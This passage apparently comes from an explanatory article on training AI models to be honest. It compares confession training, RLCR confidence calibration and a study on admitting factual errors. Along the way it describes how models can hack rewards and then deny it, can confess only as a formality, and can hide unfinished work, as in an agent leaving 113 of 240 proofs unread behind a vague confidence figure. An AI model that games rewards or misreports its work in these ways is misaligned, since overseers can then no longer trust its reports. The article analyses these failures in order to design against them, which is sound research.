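Correcting the model about such mistakes can backfire. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors in a follow-up reply and found that they then became more honest in unrelated situations. To find out why, the researchers took HLE questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. When the training data made the model say that its usual answer was false, which was true but contradicted its apparent belief, most of the wider gain in honesty disappeared. When the data instead made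 it stand by the wrong answer, much of the gain returned.

These models learned from written examples rather than rewards, so the result may not carry over to confession training. But it suggests that a judge should score a confession against what the model could have known from the transcript. A judge with an answer key would also reward admissions the model had no grounds to make, and the model might learn to confess as a formality.

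RLCR better handles cases where a model can't tell which of its patches work. If half of its doubtful patches work, its best response is to state 50% confidence in each of them. The user then knows to check those patches, but not which ones are broken.

### When the confession is honest and the answer is not

The chef's letter still has a false "(12)" after a sentence about tennis. Only someone who reads the confession will learn that the label is false, and the separate reward gives the model no reason to remove it from the letter. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour after the fact and do not prevent it.

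A developer could show the confession to the user, or have a program withhold any work that the model admits is faulty. Neither affects training as long as the developer doesn't change the task reward. But if the developer uses confessions to decide which answers to reward, an admission again lowers the model's reward. With a weak judge, hacking and denying it then becomes the best strategy, as in the right-hand column of the first table.

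The fixed form of a confession also limits what it can reveal, because a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem nobody asked about. OpenAI compared how well a monitor worked with confessions and with the model's written reasoning, mostly on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. The monitor often did worse with confessions, though they improved its results in some cases. Barak and colleagues expect tests of reward hacking to give a fairer comparison. Confessions also work for models that write no reasoning.

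RLCR puts the doubt beside the answer, where the user is more likely to see it, and directly lowers the model's reward when it overstates its confidence. But it gives only one confidence number for the whole answer, so an agent asked to review 240 proofs could state 40% confidence in its brief without saying that it had left 113 unread. The agent could report this in a confession, which has a separate entry for each objective. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR only on questions with short answers. A version for agents would need a confidence for each claim in the closing message and a grader that can check each claim.
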